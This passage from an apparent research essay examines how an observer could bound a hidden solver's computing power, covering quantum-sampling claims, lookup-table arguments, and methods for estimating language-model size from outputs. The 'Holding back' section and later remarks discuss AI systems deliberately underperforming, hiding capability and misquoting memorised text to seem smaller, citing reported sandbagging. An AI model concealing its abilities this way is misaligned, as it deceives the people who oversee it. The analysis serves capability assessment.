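The Google team's estimate of the classical time was therefore too high by a factor of several million, even for a computer much smaller than Summit. An observer who believed the estimate would have correctly concluded that the samples came from a quantum computer, but the samples were poor evidence for this, because a classical solver with Pan's method could have sent equally good ones the next day. Google's researchers were experts who had studied the problem closely, yet they missed a gain larger than the 10^6 that seemed a reasonable ceiling for a problem with decades of work behind it. They probably missed it mainly because random circuit sampling was only a few years old.

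Checking the samples is also difficult. ETN's *IBM väittää saavuttaneensa kvanttiedun* explains that a classical computer may be unable to check the result of a circuit that is too hard for it to simulate. In 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago tried to get round this with more structured circuits, which let the machine detect its own errors as it runs. They used 70 logical qubits and finished in about 15 minutes. UA.News' *IBM completed a complex quantum computation in 15 minutes* adds that encoding the qubits reduced the effective error rate tenfold. Error detection helps a laboratory check its own machine, but it would probably be less useful to an observer, since a hidden solver could invent the error reports along with the samples.

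In 2025, a team from JPMorganChase, Quantinuum and several research institutions used random circuits to get random numbers from a remote quantum computer that they didn't have to trust. They sent fresh circuits to the 56-qubit machine over the internet and required each sample within a few seconds, which they argued was too little time for anyone to simulate the circuit. They later checked some of the samples on supercomputers running at a combined 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second, and certified 71,313 bits of randomness.

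That number depends on the assumption that an adversary who might be faking the samples has at most four times the classical computing power of the supercomputer Frontier. This is a sensible assumption about a rival company or a government, but an observer can't make it about a superintelligence, because the test was supposed to help measure the superintelligence's classical computing power.

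## Whether the answers show the solver's own full effort

Every estimate so far assumes that the solver worked out the answer itself, started when the question arrived and went as fast as it could. A hidden solver may do none of these things. It will seem more powerful than it is if it looks up a stored answer or gets one from somebody else, and weaker if it withholds an answer it knows.

### A machine that only looks things up

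In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass an hour-long test with almost no computing. It would use a table of every possible conversation, like the table Aaronson describes.

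A huge team of programmers would fill in the table beforehand, so the machine would have a sensible answer to anything the judge might say. Block thought the machine still had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every clever remark.

Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without any intelligence of its own. But the person at the other end of the radio hears each question before answering it, while the programmers finish their work before the judge types anything.

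The table would be too large to build. Block considers an estimate that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. This doesn't affect his argument, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But an observer studying a real solver can rule out machines that could never exist.

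### From a sample to the whole

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and works out when a conversation becomes too long for any physically possible table to cover. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof, in which random questions leave only a small, calculable chance of error.

Shieber first generalizes from the questions the judge asked to those the judge might have asked. He says that a solver has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of messages. The observer draws *k* sequences at random and passes the solver if it responds sensibly to at least three-quarters of them. Requiring a perfect score would be unfair, since people sometimes talk nonsense too. A solver without the general capacity could still pass by luck, but Shieber calculates that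 the chance is below e^(−*k*/16), where e is about 2.718. This upper limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

For 300 trials, Shieber gives a chance of about 1 in 10^10, but his formula comes to about 1 in 140 million. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because the formula only sets an upper limit on the chance. A solver that could handle exactly half the sequences would pass about 1 time in 10^18, the same chance as a fair coin landing heads at least 225 times in 300 tosses.

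A table of good replies to 300 particular conversations takes very little space, but a table that gave a solver the general capacity would need entries for more than half of all possible conversations. If the judge's side of a conversation carries *n* bits of information, there are 2^*n* possibilities, so each extra bit doubles the size of the table.

Shieber then estimates how much information the universe could hold. He divides space into cubes 10^−35 metres across, about the smallest scale at which current physics makes sense, and allows one bit per cube, or 10^105 bits per cubic metre. He takes the volume of the universe to be at most 10^79 cubic metres, which gives 10^184 bits, and rounds this up to 10^200. Since 2^664 is about 10^200, the universe could not hold a complete table once the judge's side of the conversation reaches about 670 bits.

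English carries about one bit of information per character, because context makes most letters easy to predict. A 670-bit conversation is therefore about 670 characters, or 140 words, and takes less than a minute to say.

The result hardly changes even if the estimate of the universe's memory is badly wrong. With 10^1200 bits, the critical length would rise only to about 800 words. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, uses a tighter physical limit of 10^120 bits, which would reduce the critical length to about 80 words. That limit depends on a region's surface area and holds however finely matter can be divided, so it also counts against Block's suggestion that infinitely divisible matter might let the whole table fit in a space the size of a human head.

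### What passing the test proves

The sampling step assumes that the observer draws questions at random from all possible conversations and that the solver doesn't know the questions in advance. Real judges tend to ask about the weather, the news and whether they are talking to a machine. If the solver can predict the topics, it may need a much smaller table. The observer must also be able to recognise a sensible reply.

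Even with ideal questions, Shieber's argument rules out only a table with a separate entry for each conversation. Block also imagined a hybrid machine that combined a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone mentioned their father, the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Nobody has fooled a determined judge for long with such tricks, but a more successful hybrid might need very little computing.

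A solver that passes a long enough random test must be computing at least some of its replies. The test doesn't show how fast it computes, because nobody has proved a useful minimum for the number of operations a conversation takes. Block describes a machine that imitates a person by calculating the movements of all the elementary particles in that person's body. If it could run fast enough to keep up, it would give the same replies as the person while doing vastly more computing than a brain presumably needs.

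The counting argument works better for factoring. There are more than 10^244 products of two 125-digit primes, so even a universe with 10^200 bits couldn't store the factors of them all. Even if a solver had stored the factors of 10^30 products, the chance that a randomly chosen product was among them would be about 1 in 10^214. An observer who picks two fresh random primes can therefore dismiss a stored answer after one question.

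### Where would the table come from?

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that Block was too quick to call his machine unintelligent. He begins with its size. Even if the judge may type only about 85 words at a time, mostly common ones, there are about 10^367 possible messages, so fifty exchanges would need a table with more than 10^17,000 entries. Something has to produce the replies in that table.

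Suppose an actor answers the judge live while pretending to be Aunt Bertha. The judge is talking to the actor, and the machine is only a relay. Suppose instead that 10^367 actors each record a reply to one possible message, and the machine plays back whichever recording fits. McDermott thinks the machine is still a relay, with a delay. The actors could work two messages ahead, then three, until they had recorded replies for every possible conversation before the judge arrived. He sees no point at which a longer delay would turn the relay into a machine that produces its own answers.

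A computer program could also produce the replies. Software called a compiler can speed up a program by working out some of its results in advance. McDermott shows how to do this to an intelligent program until nothing is left to work out. At each stage, the compiler lists every message the judge could type next and calculates the reply beforehand. The final result is Block's table. The program behaves the same way throughout, so McDermott argues that nobody can simply assume it lost its intelligence along the way.

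Arguments from gradual change need some caution, since the same reasoning could show that a heap of sand is still a heap however many grains you remove. Block can reply that intelligence decreases gradually as stored results replace thinking, even if there is no sharp line. An observer interested in computing power doesn't have to settle this, because in both of McDermott's versions someone or something did an enormous amount of computing before the conversation began, and the machine that talks to the judge does almost none. Good answers show that the computing happened at some point, but the solver may be unable to repeat it.

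### Answers prepared in advance

A solver doesn't need a table of everything if it can guess what the observer will ask. If it had a head start of *s* seconds, the earlier inequality for its speed becomes

*r* ≥ *c*(*n*) / (*t* + *s*).

If a solver with no head start takes 100 seconds to answer a problem using a method that requires 10^20 operations, it must perform at least 10^18 operations a second. But if the problem had been public since 1991, like the first RSA challenge numbers, the solver could have been working on it for 35 years, or about 1.1 × 10^9 seconds. The minimum would then fall to about 9 × 10^10 operations a second, which an ordinary computer can achieve.

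The solver may also have stolen the answer, which is why Branwen rejected the published RSA numbers in *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate*. Theft is an even greater concern with a superintelligence, which may find it much easier to break into a computer than to factor a 617-digit number.

If the observer chooses the primes at random just before the test and keeps them secret, the solver can't have stored the answer or worked on it beforehand. But the observer can't easily convince anyone else of this. Shieber compares the problem with a "cooked demo", in which a judge asks only about topics that the machine's designers have prepared. The transcript looks impressive, but an outsider can't tell whether the questions were fresh. An outsider also can't tell whether a published list of numbers and their factors came from a solver, because the observer could have made it up.

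Branwen's remedy, a number from a procedure that outsiders can check, would remove that suspicion. But such a number is rarely a product of two primes of similar length. Its largest prime factor is usually much longer than the next largest, which can make the number easier to factor. It might even be prime, although the observer can check for that quickly.

New questions offer less protection against work done in advance that helps with every question of the same kind. For example, if the list of numbers is fixed, a solver can process it before the observer sends any totals. Changing the list as well as the total, or switching to a different type of problem without warning, is safer.

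### Answers from someone else

Block tells a story about a man called Jones who knows nothing about chess strategy but plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first grandmaster to move, plays the same move against the second, and then plays the second's reply against the first, so the grandmasters are really playing each other.

Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same in a Turing test. It talks to two judges at once and passes each judge's messages to the other. Both judges get sensible replies to whatever they ask, because a human is writing them. In a similar trick that cryptographers call "mafia fraud", an impostor forwards each security question to the person being impersonated and sends back the correct response.

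Random questions don't stop a go-between, because it can forward them to a helper. Short deadlines help only a little. At the speed of light, a ten-millisecond deadline still allows a helper up to 1,500 kilometres away, and no deadline can exclude a rented data centre in the next building. Very short deadlines also limit how much computing the observer can ask for.

A correct answer to a fresh question therefore sets a minimum for the combined resources of the solver and everyone it could consult in time. This is enough for some purposes, since someone worried about what a superintelligence could do may not care whether it owns or rents its computers. And if no known machine could have produced the answer with any known method, a go-between must have got it from a solver that has an unknown machine or method.

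### Holding back

The danger so far has been overestimating the solver's power, but the solver can also make itself look weaker than it is by refusing to answer, giving a wrong answer or delaying the right one.

Block distinguishes a system's disposition, what it would actually do when asked a question, from its capacity, what it would do if it also had suitable beliefs and desires. An observer sees only what the solver is disposed to do. A machine that believed acting intelligently was against its interests would keep its capacity to answer well but have no disposition to do so.

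OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025 that some AI models deliberately underperformed in controlled tests.

Holding back doesn't affect minimum estimates. Suppose the solver can perform *R* operations a second but uses only a fraction *f* of its hardware, then waits *d* seconds before replying. The observer sees a total time of

*t* = *c*(*n*) / (*f* × *R*) + *d*.

Since *f* is at most 1 and *d* is at least 0, the estimate *c*(*n*)/*t* cannot exceed *R*. For example, a solver that performs 10^18 operations a second needs 100 seconds for a method that takes 10^20 operations. If it then waits a day before answering, an observer who knows the method will calculate about 1.2 × 10^15 operations a second. This is roughly 870 times too low but still a valid minimum.

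No maximum survives, because *f* could be as small as the solver likes and *d* as long. Even if the observer knew exactly which method the solver used, a slow answer would be compatible with any amount of unused hardware. A refusal is the limiting case, in which the wait never ends. (Refusals can also lower estimates of a language model's size when those estimates depend on how many questions it answers.)

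Delays can also mislead the observer about the method. McDermott points out that a table imitating Aunt Bertha would have to store a time for every character as well as the words of each reply. She would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so instant answers to both would reveal the machine. A solver tested on problems of increasing size could likewise delay its answers so that its times rose eightfold with each doubling in size, and the observer would conclude that it was using a cubic method. It could also answer promptly up to some chosen size and then stop, as if it had reached the limit of its hardware.

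The solver can make a fast method look slow by delaying its answer, but it can't make a slow method look fast. This makes it harder to identify a quantum solver by comparing factoring with hashing. A solver that factors a 617-digit number in a week but fails an 80-bit hash search may have a quantum computer or a new factoring method. It may also have an enormous classical computer that it chose not to use on the hash search.

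### When failure is informative

A solver that fails on purpose can reveal that it knows the answers. Suppose the observer asks 100 hard yes-or-no questions. A solver that has no idea will get about 50 right by guessing, and its chance of getting 10 or fewer right is about 1.5 × 10^−17. If the solver gets 90 wrong, it almost certainly knows most of the answers and is reversing them, so its wrong answers set the same kind of minimum on its resources as right ones would. A more careful solver would answer at random, and the observer couldn't distinguish it from one that didn't know.

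When a failure looks genuine, the observer has to judge how likely a capable solver would be to hide its ability. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the solver can solve a certain problem, and the solver fails. That chance falls to about 9 per cent if a capable solver would hold back 10 per cent of the time, but only to about 47 per cent if it would hold back 90 per cent of the time. Repeating the test may not help, because a solver that has decided to hide its ability will fail every time.

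Incentives can make a solver less likely to hide computing power. A Bitcoin miner who leaves profitable machines idle loses the income from the blocks those machines would have found. The network's hash rate is therefore a reasonable guide to how much mining hardware is worth running, although it leaves out old machines that cost more in electricity than they earn. An observer could try to create a similar incentive by offering the solver something it wants for each correct answer.

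A reward will bring out a solver's full effort only if the solver values it more than keeping its ability secret. Someone who could factor 617-digit numbers might read other people's encrypted messages for years, as long as nobody found out, so an unclaimed prize for factoring one is weak evidence that nobody can. With a superintelligence, the observer may not know what it wants or what it would gain by seeming weak. A large enough reward makes failures more informative, but it also gives a weaker solver a reason to steal answers or get help, so the observer would need fresh, secret questions even more.

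## What sizing language models from their outputs has shown

An observer can check a sizing method against the known sizes of some language models, which nobody can do with a hypothetical superintelligence. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its size is usually measured by its number of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameter counts of their main models secret, but other developers publish *open* models that anyone can download and measure. An observer can measure a method's error on open models before applying it to *closed* ones.

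Parameters are a form of memory, so their count reflects only one part of computing capacity. People often confuse it with training compute, which is the total number of operations used to make the model, and with computing per answer, which is the number of operations the finished model performs each time someone uses it. A model can have many parameters and still do little computing per answer.

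### Why obscure facts should reveal size

A model can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text, but it can't deduce the founding year of a small town in Maine. The year has to be stored in its parameters during training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) bases a sizing method on this difference between what a model can work out and what it has to store.

If we know only that a founding year lies between about 1500 and 2025, there are some 500 possibilities, and identifying the right one takes about 9 bits, since 2^9 is 512. Li takes the capacity of a parameter from two earlier sets of experiments, which found about 2 bits and about 3.6 bits per parameter. At those rates, a model with a trillion parameters could store between 2 and 3.6 trillion bits of facts, or 250 to 450 gigabytes.

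Better training might store more facts per parameter, but a parameter stored as a 16-bit number can't hold more than 16 bits, so no method could improve on 2 bits per parameter by more than a factor of eight. This puts the observer in a much better position than with factoring, where nobody can put a useful limit on the unknown gain.

The answers themselves take up almost no room in a model, so their total size is a poor measure of the model's. If a model gets 1,400 questions right and each answer is worth 9 bits, those answers amount to 12,600 bits, which would fit in 3,500 parameters. The random-data test doesn't have this problem, because the observer supplies all the data and knows how much there was to store. With facts, the observer has to treat the questions as a sample from a huge body of equally obscure facts, whose size is unknown. Li gets round this by calibrating against the number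 of questions that open models of known size get right, rather than counting facts.

### From 1,400 questions to 9.7 trillion parameters

Li's questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. A question's tier depends on which of six models of increasing size answer it correctly. For example, a question belongs in the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion doesn't. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the fifth includes one about the year Eliot, in York County, Maine, was founded (1810). The seventh contains questions that none of the six models answered correctly, such as where the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, ends (in the Soyana). Many of the harder questions ask for a little-known computer scientist's research field and one piece of their work.

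Another AI model marks the answers. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. (Some partly correct answers earned half a point.) The overall score was the average of the seven tier averages. Across 89 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the scores lay close to the line

score = 0.147 × log₁₀ *N* + 0.132,

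where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds 14.7 percentage points. To size a closed model, Li put its score into the equation and solved for *N*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 per cent, which makes log₁₀ *N* about 3.99. That gives 9.7 trillion parameters, allowing for rounding in the constants.

Because of the logarithm, a small error in the score becomes a large error in the size. An error of one percentage point changes the estimate by about 17 per cent, and an error of seven points changes it by a factor of three. Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.59, and 88 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of three. Some predictions were much further off. The method put a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model at 490 billion and Meta's Llama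 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion.

The 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.5 therefore ran from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion parameters. Even this interval may have been too narrow, because the central estimate was six times the size of the largest open model. Li acknowledges that very few models above a trillion parameters support the line.

### A second look at the estimate

Two independent researchers reran Li's analysis and found that the program replaced every negative tier score with zero, although the paper said that a tier's score could be negative.

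Replacing negative scores with zeros raises small models' averages the most, because small models tend to guess at questions they can't answer. Suppose a small model scores 0.8, 0.3, −0.2, −0.5, −0.6, −0.7 and −0.7 on the seven tiers. Its average is −0.23, but it rises to 0.16 if zeros replace the negative scores. A large model has fewer negative scores, so its average changes less. The line then rises less steeply with size and reaches GPT-5.5's score at a much larger model size.

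The researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several people or places shared the name in the question. After they removed these questions and allowed negative scores, their estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They took the sixfold drop as evidence that the method depends too much on scoring choices, and did not offer 1.5 trillion as the model's true size. Their version isn't obviously right either, since allowing negative scores made the line fit the open models less well.

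Li accepted the criticism. He said that he and his AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that he had known it was premature. He also said that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. His estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters across a dozen combinations of scoring rules and calibration models.

Li's revised paper scores a wrong answer as zero, the same as a refusal. No tier can then score below zero, so it no longer matters whether the program replaces negative scores. With 93 open models, the median error is a factor of 1.48, and the 90 per cent interval extends about 3.2-fold in either direction. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

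The new rule is simpler, but calibration can't show that it is correct. With no penalty for wrong answers, the estimates are 2.2 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.54 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A penalty of two points reverses the order, with estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 trillion. But the line fits the open models about equally well under both rules, explaining between 91 and 92 per cent of the variation in their scores. The penalty affects the two closed models differently because GPT-4.1 nearly always guesses when unsure, while Claude models often decline to answer.

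Refusals can make a model look much smaller than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent under the revised rule, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 per cent. These scores would imply that the newer model is about 22 times smaller. But Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15 per cent for the older model, and Li thinks it probably had many of the answers. Training a model to be cautious is enough to cause this, even if the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

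### Completing famous sentences

Whether a model's training data includes an obscure fact depends partly on which web pages its developer happened to collect. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) avoids this problem by using texts so common that every large model has probably been trained on them many times. The 37 texts include *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the United States Constitution.

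He gives the model a fragment of 4 to 24 words from a random place in one of these texts and asks for the next word. For each text he uses six fragment lengths and 100 fragments of each length. He phrases each request in five ways and counts a success if any of the five replies is right. He uses four obscure recent texts as a baseline for how well the model guesses words in writing it probably hasn't memorised. This gives 444 measurements per model, including results both with and without the baseline subtracted.

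A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then finds the weighted combination of these measurements that varies most from model to model. This reduces each model to a single number, *z*. Nikolić calibrated it on 19 *dense* models, in which every parameter takes part in producing every token, and found that

size in billions of parameters ≈ 41.18 × e^(0.62*z*).

Adding 1 to *z* therefore multiplies the estimated size by about 1.86. The 19 models ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters. When he left out each one in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual size.

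Nikolić also compares models in pairs, calculating how much more accurate one is than the other on each text. If neither model were more accurate overall, each text would be equally likely to favour either one, so a consistent lead across the 37 texts would be unlikely to arise by chance. When this test indicated that one of two dense models was larger, it was correct about 90 per cent of the time.

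Many of the largest models are *mixture-of-experts* models rather than dense ones. They contain many separate groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, Nikolić claims only a minimum size, which is either half the formula's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats, whichever is larger. The minimum held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models he tried, but it ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of the true size. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, the minimum was 111 billion.

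Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't show more capacity than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. But the formula put WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters, at 302 billion, and only halving the estimate brought it below the true figure. The halved estimate has worked as a minimum on 16 models, but that doesn't prove it always will.

Among closed models, Nikolić finds at least 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 111 billion for GPT-5.4. Li's first paper estimated 5.3 trillion and 1.0 trillion for the same models. The figures are compatible only because Nikolić's minimums are so low. The results conflict more clearly for Anthropic's small Haiku models. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5, Li's estimate fell from 158 to 65 billion parameters, while Nikolić's estimate before halving rose from 51 to 99 billion. Nikolić attributes the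 fall in Li's figures to stricter refusals.

Nikolić's method assumes that all the models were trained on the popular texts about equally often. To check this, he ranked the texts by how accurately each of 56 models completed them. The rankings agreed closely across models, with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. This is good evidence that the texts' relative popularity is similar across the models' training data, but it doesn't show that every model was trained on them equally often, because a developer who trained on all 37 texts twice as often would get much the same ranking with higher accuracy.

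He also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the model's size. A developer could make a model look smaller than it is by training it to forget public-domain books. A superintelligence could make itself look smaller without the developer's help by deliberately misquoting texts it remembers, such as *Hamlet*.

### Token probabilities and response times

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, a method intended to recover a model's design. Besides the model's text, it requires the service to report the probability that the model gave to each token it produced, and the observer to time the replies.

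Just before choosing a token, a model has a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is its *hidden dimension*. It converts them into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. Each score is a weighted sum of the same *d* numbers, and the weights are the same for every prompt. For example, if *d* is 2 and the numbers are *a* and *b*, three of the tokens might have the scores *a* + *b*, *a* − *b* and 2*a*. The third score is then the sum of the first two, whatever the prompt. In general, at most *d* of the scores can vary independently, so an observer who collects enough scores from enough prompts can find *d* by counting the independent ones.

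Most services now report a probability only for the token the model chose, so NightVision uses prompts made from emoji, Braille, Hebrew letters and other symbols, which make many tokens about equally likely. It repeats each prompt, up to a million times, until it has probabilities for the same set of tokens across many prompts.

Earlier methods found *d* by using a feature that let customers raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. Most companies have since restricted that feature, perhaps because of those methods. NightVision needs 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the earlier methods, with a median of about 4 × 10^11 per model, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens.

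The observer then estimates *L*, the number of layers, or stages of calculation, that a prompt passes through. For a long prompt of ℓ tokens, the time before the reply begins grows roughly as *L* × ℓ² × *d*. The observer can use *d* and this time to solve for *L*, then calculate the parameter count by assuming a standard design. If *L* is 32 and *d* is 4,096, each layer has about 13*d*² parameters, or 218 million, so the layers contain about 7 billion. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back add another billion, making 8 billion in all.

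NightVision's timing step estimates how much computation a model performed, taking the hardware's speed as known from timing other models. If the hidden machine were twice as fast as the observer thought, the observer would estimate half the true number of layers. NightVision therefore can't be used to work out how fast an unknown machine is, which is what an observer of a hidden solver wants to know.

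Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Their estimates of *d* were off by 23 per cent on average. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of the parameter count were off by about 53 per cent on average when they used the true *d*, and about 65 per cent when they had to estimate it. For smaller models the error was often above 100 per cent, because the simple formula for response time doesn't work well for them.

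| Method | What it needs | Open models tested | Error on those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, revised | text | 93, up to 1.6 trillion parameters | median factor of 1.48; 86 per cent within a factor of three |
| Nikolić, dense models | text | 19, from 8 to 405 billion | all within a factor of two |
| Nikolić, mixture-of-experts models | text | 16, from 80 billion to 1 trillion | minimum only, at 11 to 86 per cent of the true size |
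| Ellis and colleagues | text, token probabilities and response times | 32, up to 30 billion | average of about 65 per cent for the larger models |

These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about factoring methods. But they come from models built in similar ways and trained on much the same public text. Most closed models are also probably larger than nearly all the calibration models. For a superintelligence of unknown design, the observer would have no comparable models of known size.

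### Why reasoning tests give the wrong size

Hard reasoning problems are a less reliable guide to a model's size than the founding years of towns, because developers keep finding ways to get better reasoning from the same number of parameters. According to the *densing law*, an estimate of how quickly this happens, capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months.

Doubling every 3.5 months comes to about an elevenfold gain per year (2^(12/3.5)). If the law holds, a model with 10 billion parameters can match last year's model with 110 billion, so an observer who calibrated a reasoning test on last year's models would think this year's model was about eleven times larger than it is. The exact rate is doubtful, though. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on a widely used exam. That is a tenfold gain in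 three years, whereas the law predicts more than a thousandfold.

Li found no sign that newer models recall more rare facts than older models of the same size. The study estimated how the rare-fact scores of 96 open models, released between September 2023 and April 2026, depended on size and release date. If the densing law applied, the score of a model of fixed size would have risen by 1.17 percentage points a month. Instead it fell by 0.10 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.31 to +0.08, which is consistent with no change. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models of fixed size did improve, by about 2 points a month.

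The two researchers who had criticised Li's size estimates tried several ways of overturning this result, with and without negative scores, but it held each time. They did object to Li calling it a falsification of the densing law, because the law was about skills such as reasoning and coding, and nobody had claimed that it covered the recall of obscure facts.

The trial's most useful finding for the observer is probably that the unknown gain depends on what the probe tests. For storing rare facts, the gain seems to have stayed close to 1 for two and a half years, while for reasoning it grew fast enough to make a calibration inaccurate within months. A test of rare facts can still go out of date if developers stop training on obscure web pages and use more artificial reasoning exercises. Their models will then know fewer rare facts for their size, and estimates of that size will be too low.

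### Estimating training compute

Training compute is harder to infer than size, because a developer can reach the same ability with more operations or with better methods. To separate the two effects, researchers need models whose abilities they can compare and whose training compute they already know. If a model from 2024 took 10^25 operations to train, and one from 2025 reached the same ability with 2 × 10^24, training became five times more efficient in that year.

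The comparison needs a common scale, because developers replace old tests as models approach full marks, and models released years apart may have few tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this problem. But even a perfect scale would measure only ability, so the figure for training compute has to come from the developer or from an estimate based on how many chips the developer used and for how long. Without that figure, the scores determine only the product of compute and efficiency, just as a hidden solver's answers determine only the product of hardware and method.

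The estimate then depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency improvement. Suppose matching a closed model's scores would have taken 10^27 operations with the methods of two years ago. If efficiency triples every year, it has risen ninefold since then, and the model took about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If efficiency rises sixtyfold every year, it has risen by a factor of 3,600, and the model took about 2.8 × 10^23 operations. The two estimates differ by a factor of 400.

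The densing law's rate falls between these two. If the amount of training text stays the same, a model with an eleventh of the parameters takes about an eleventh of the operations to train. After two years at that rate, the model in the example would take roughly 9 × 10^24 operations to train.

### Computing per answer

Many recent models can work through a problem at length before replying, which takes far more computing than answering at once but hardly affects Li's estimates. Turning on this reasoning raised scores on his questions by only about 2 points on average, because thinking for longer can help a model retrieve a fact but can't provide one it never stored. In the first version of the paper, GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that spends longer on each answer, scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5, which corresponds to 5 per cent more parameters.

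The gap between size and computing is even wider in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In Li's revised results, total parameters explain 67 per cent of the variation in these models' scores, while parameters used per token explain 41 per cent. Part of this difference arises because the open models use fairly similar numbers of parameters per token, which makes any relationship harder to see. But the difference is also what we would expect if facts are stored across all the experts.

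The open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Producing a token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter in use, or about 34 billion operations here. An observer who correctly inferred the total number of parameters, but assumed that the model used all of them for each token, would calculate 794 billion operations per token, about 23 times the actual number.

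If the text arrives at 50 tokens a second, the true rate is about 1.7 × 10^12 operations a second, but the observer would infer 4 × 10^13. Both figures cover only the computing behind a single reply. The company may be running thousands of copies of the model for other customers, and every copy would give the same answers to Li's questions.
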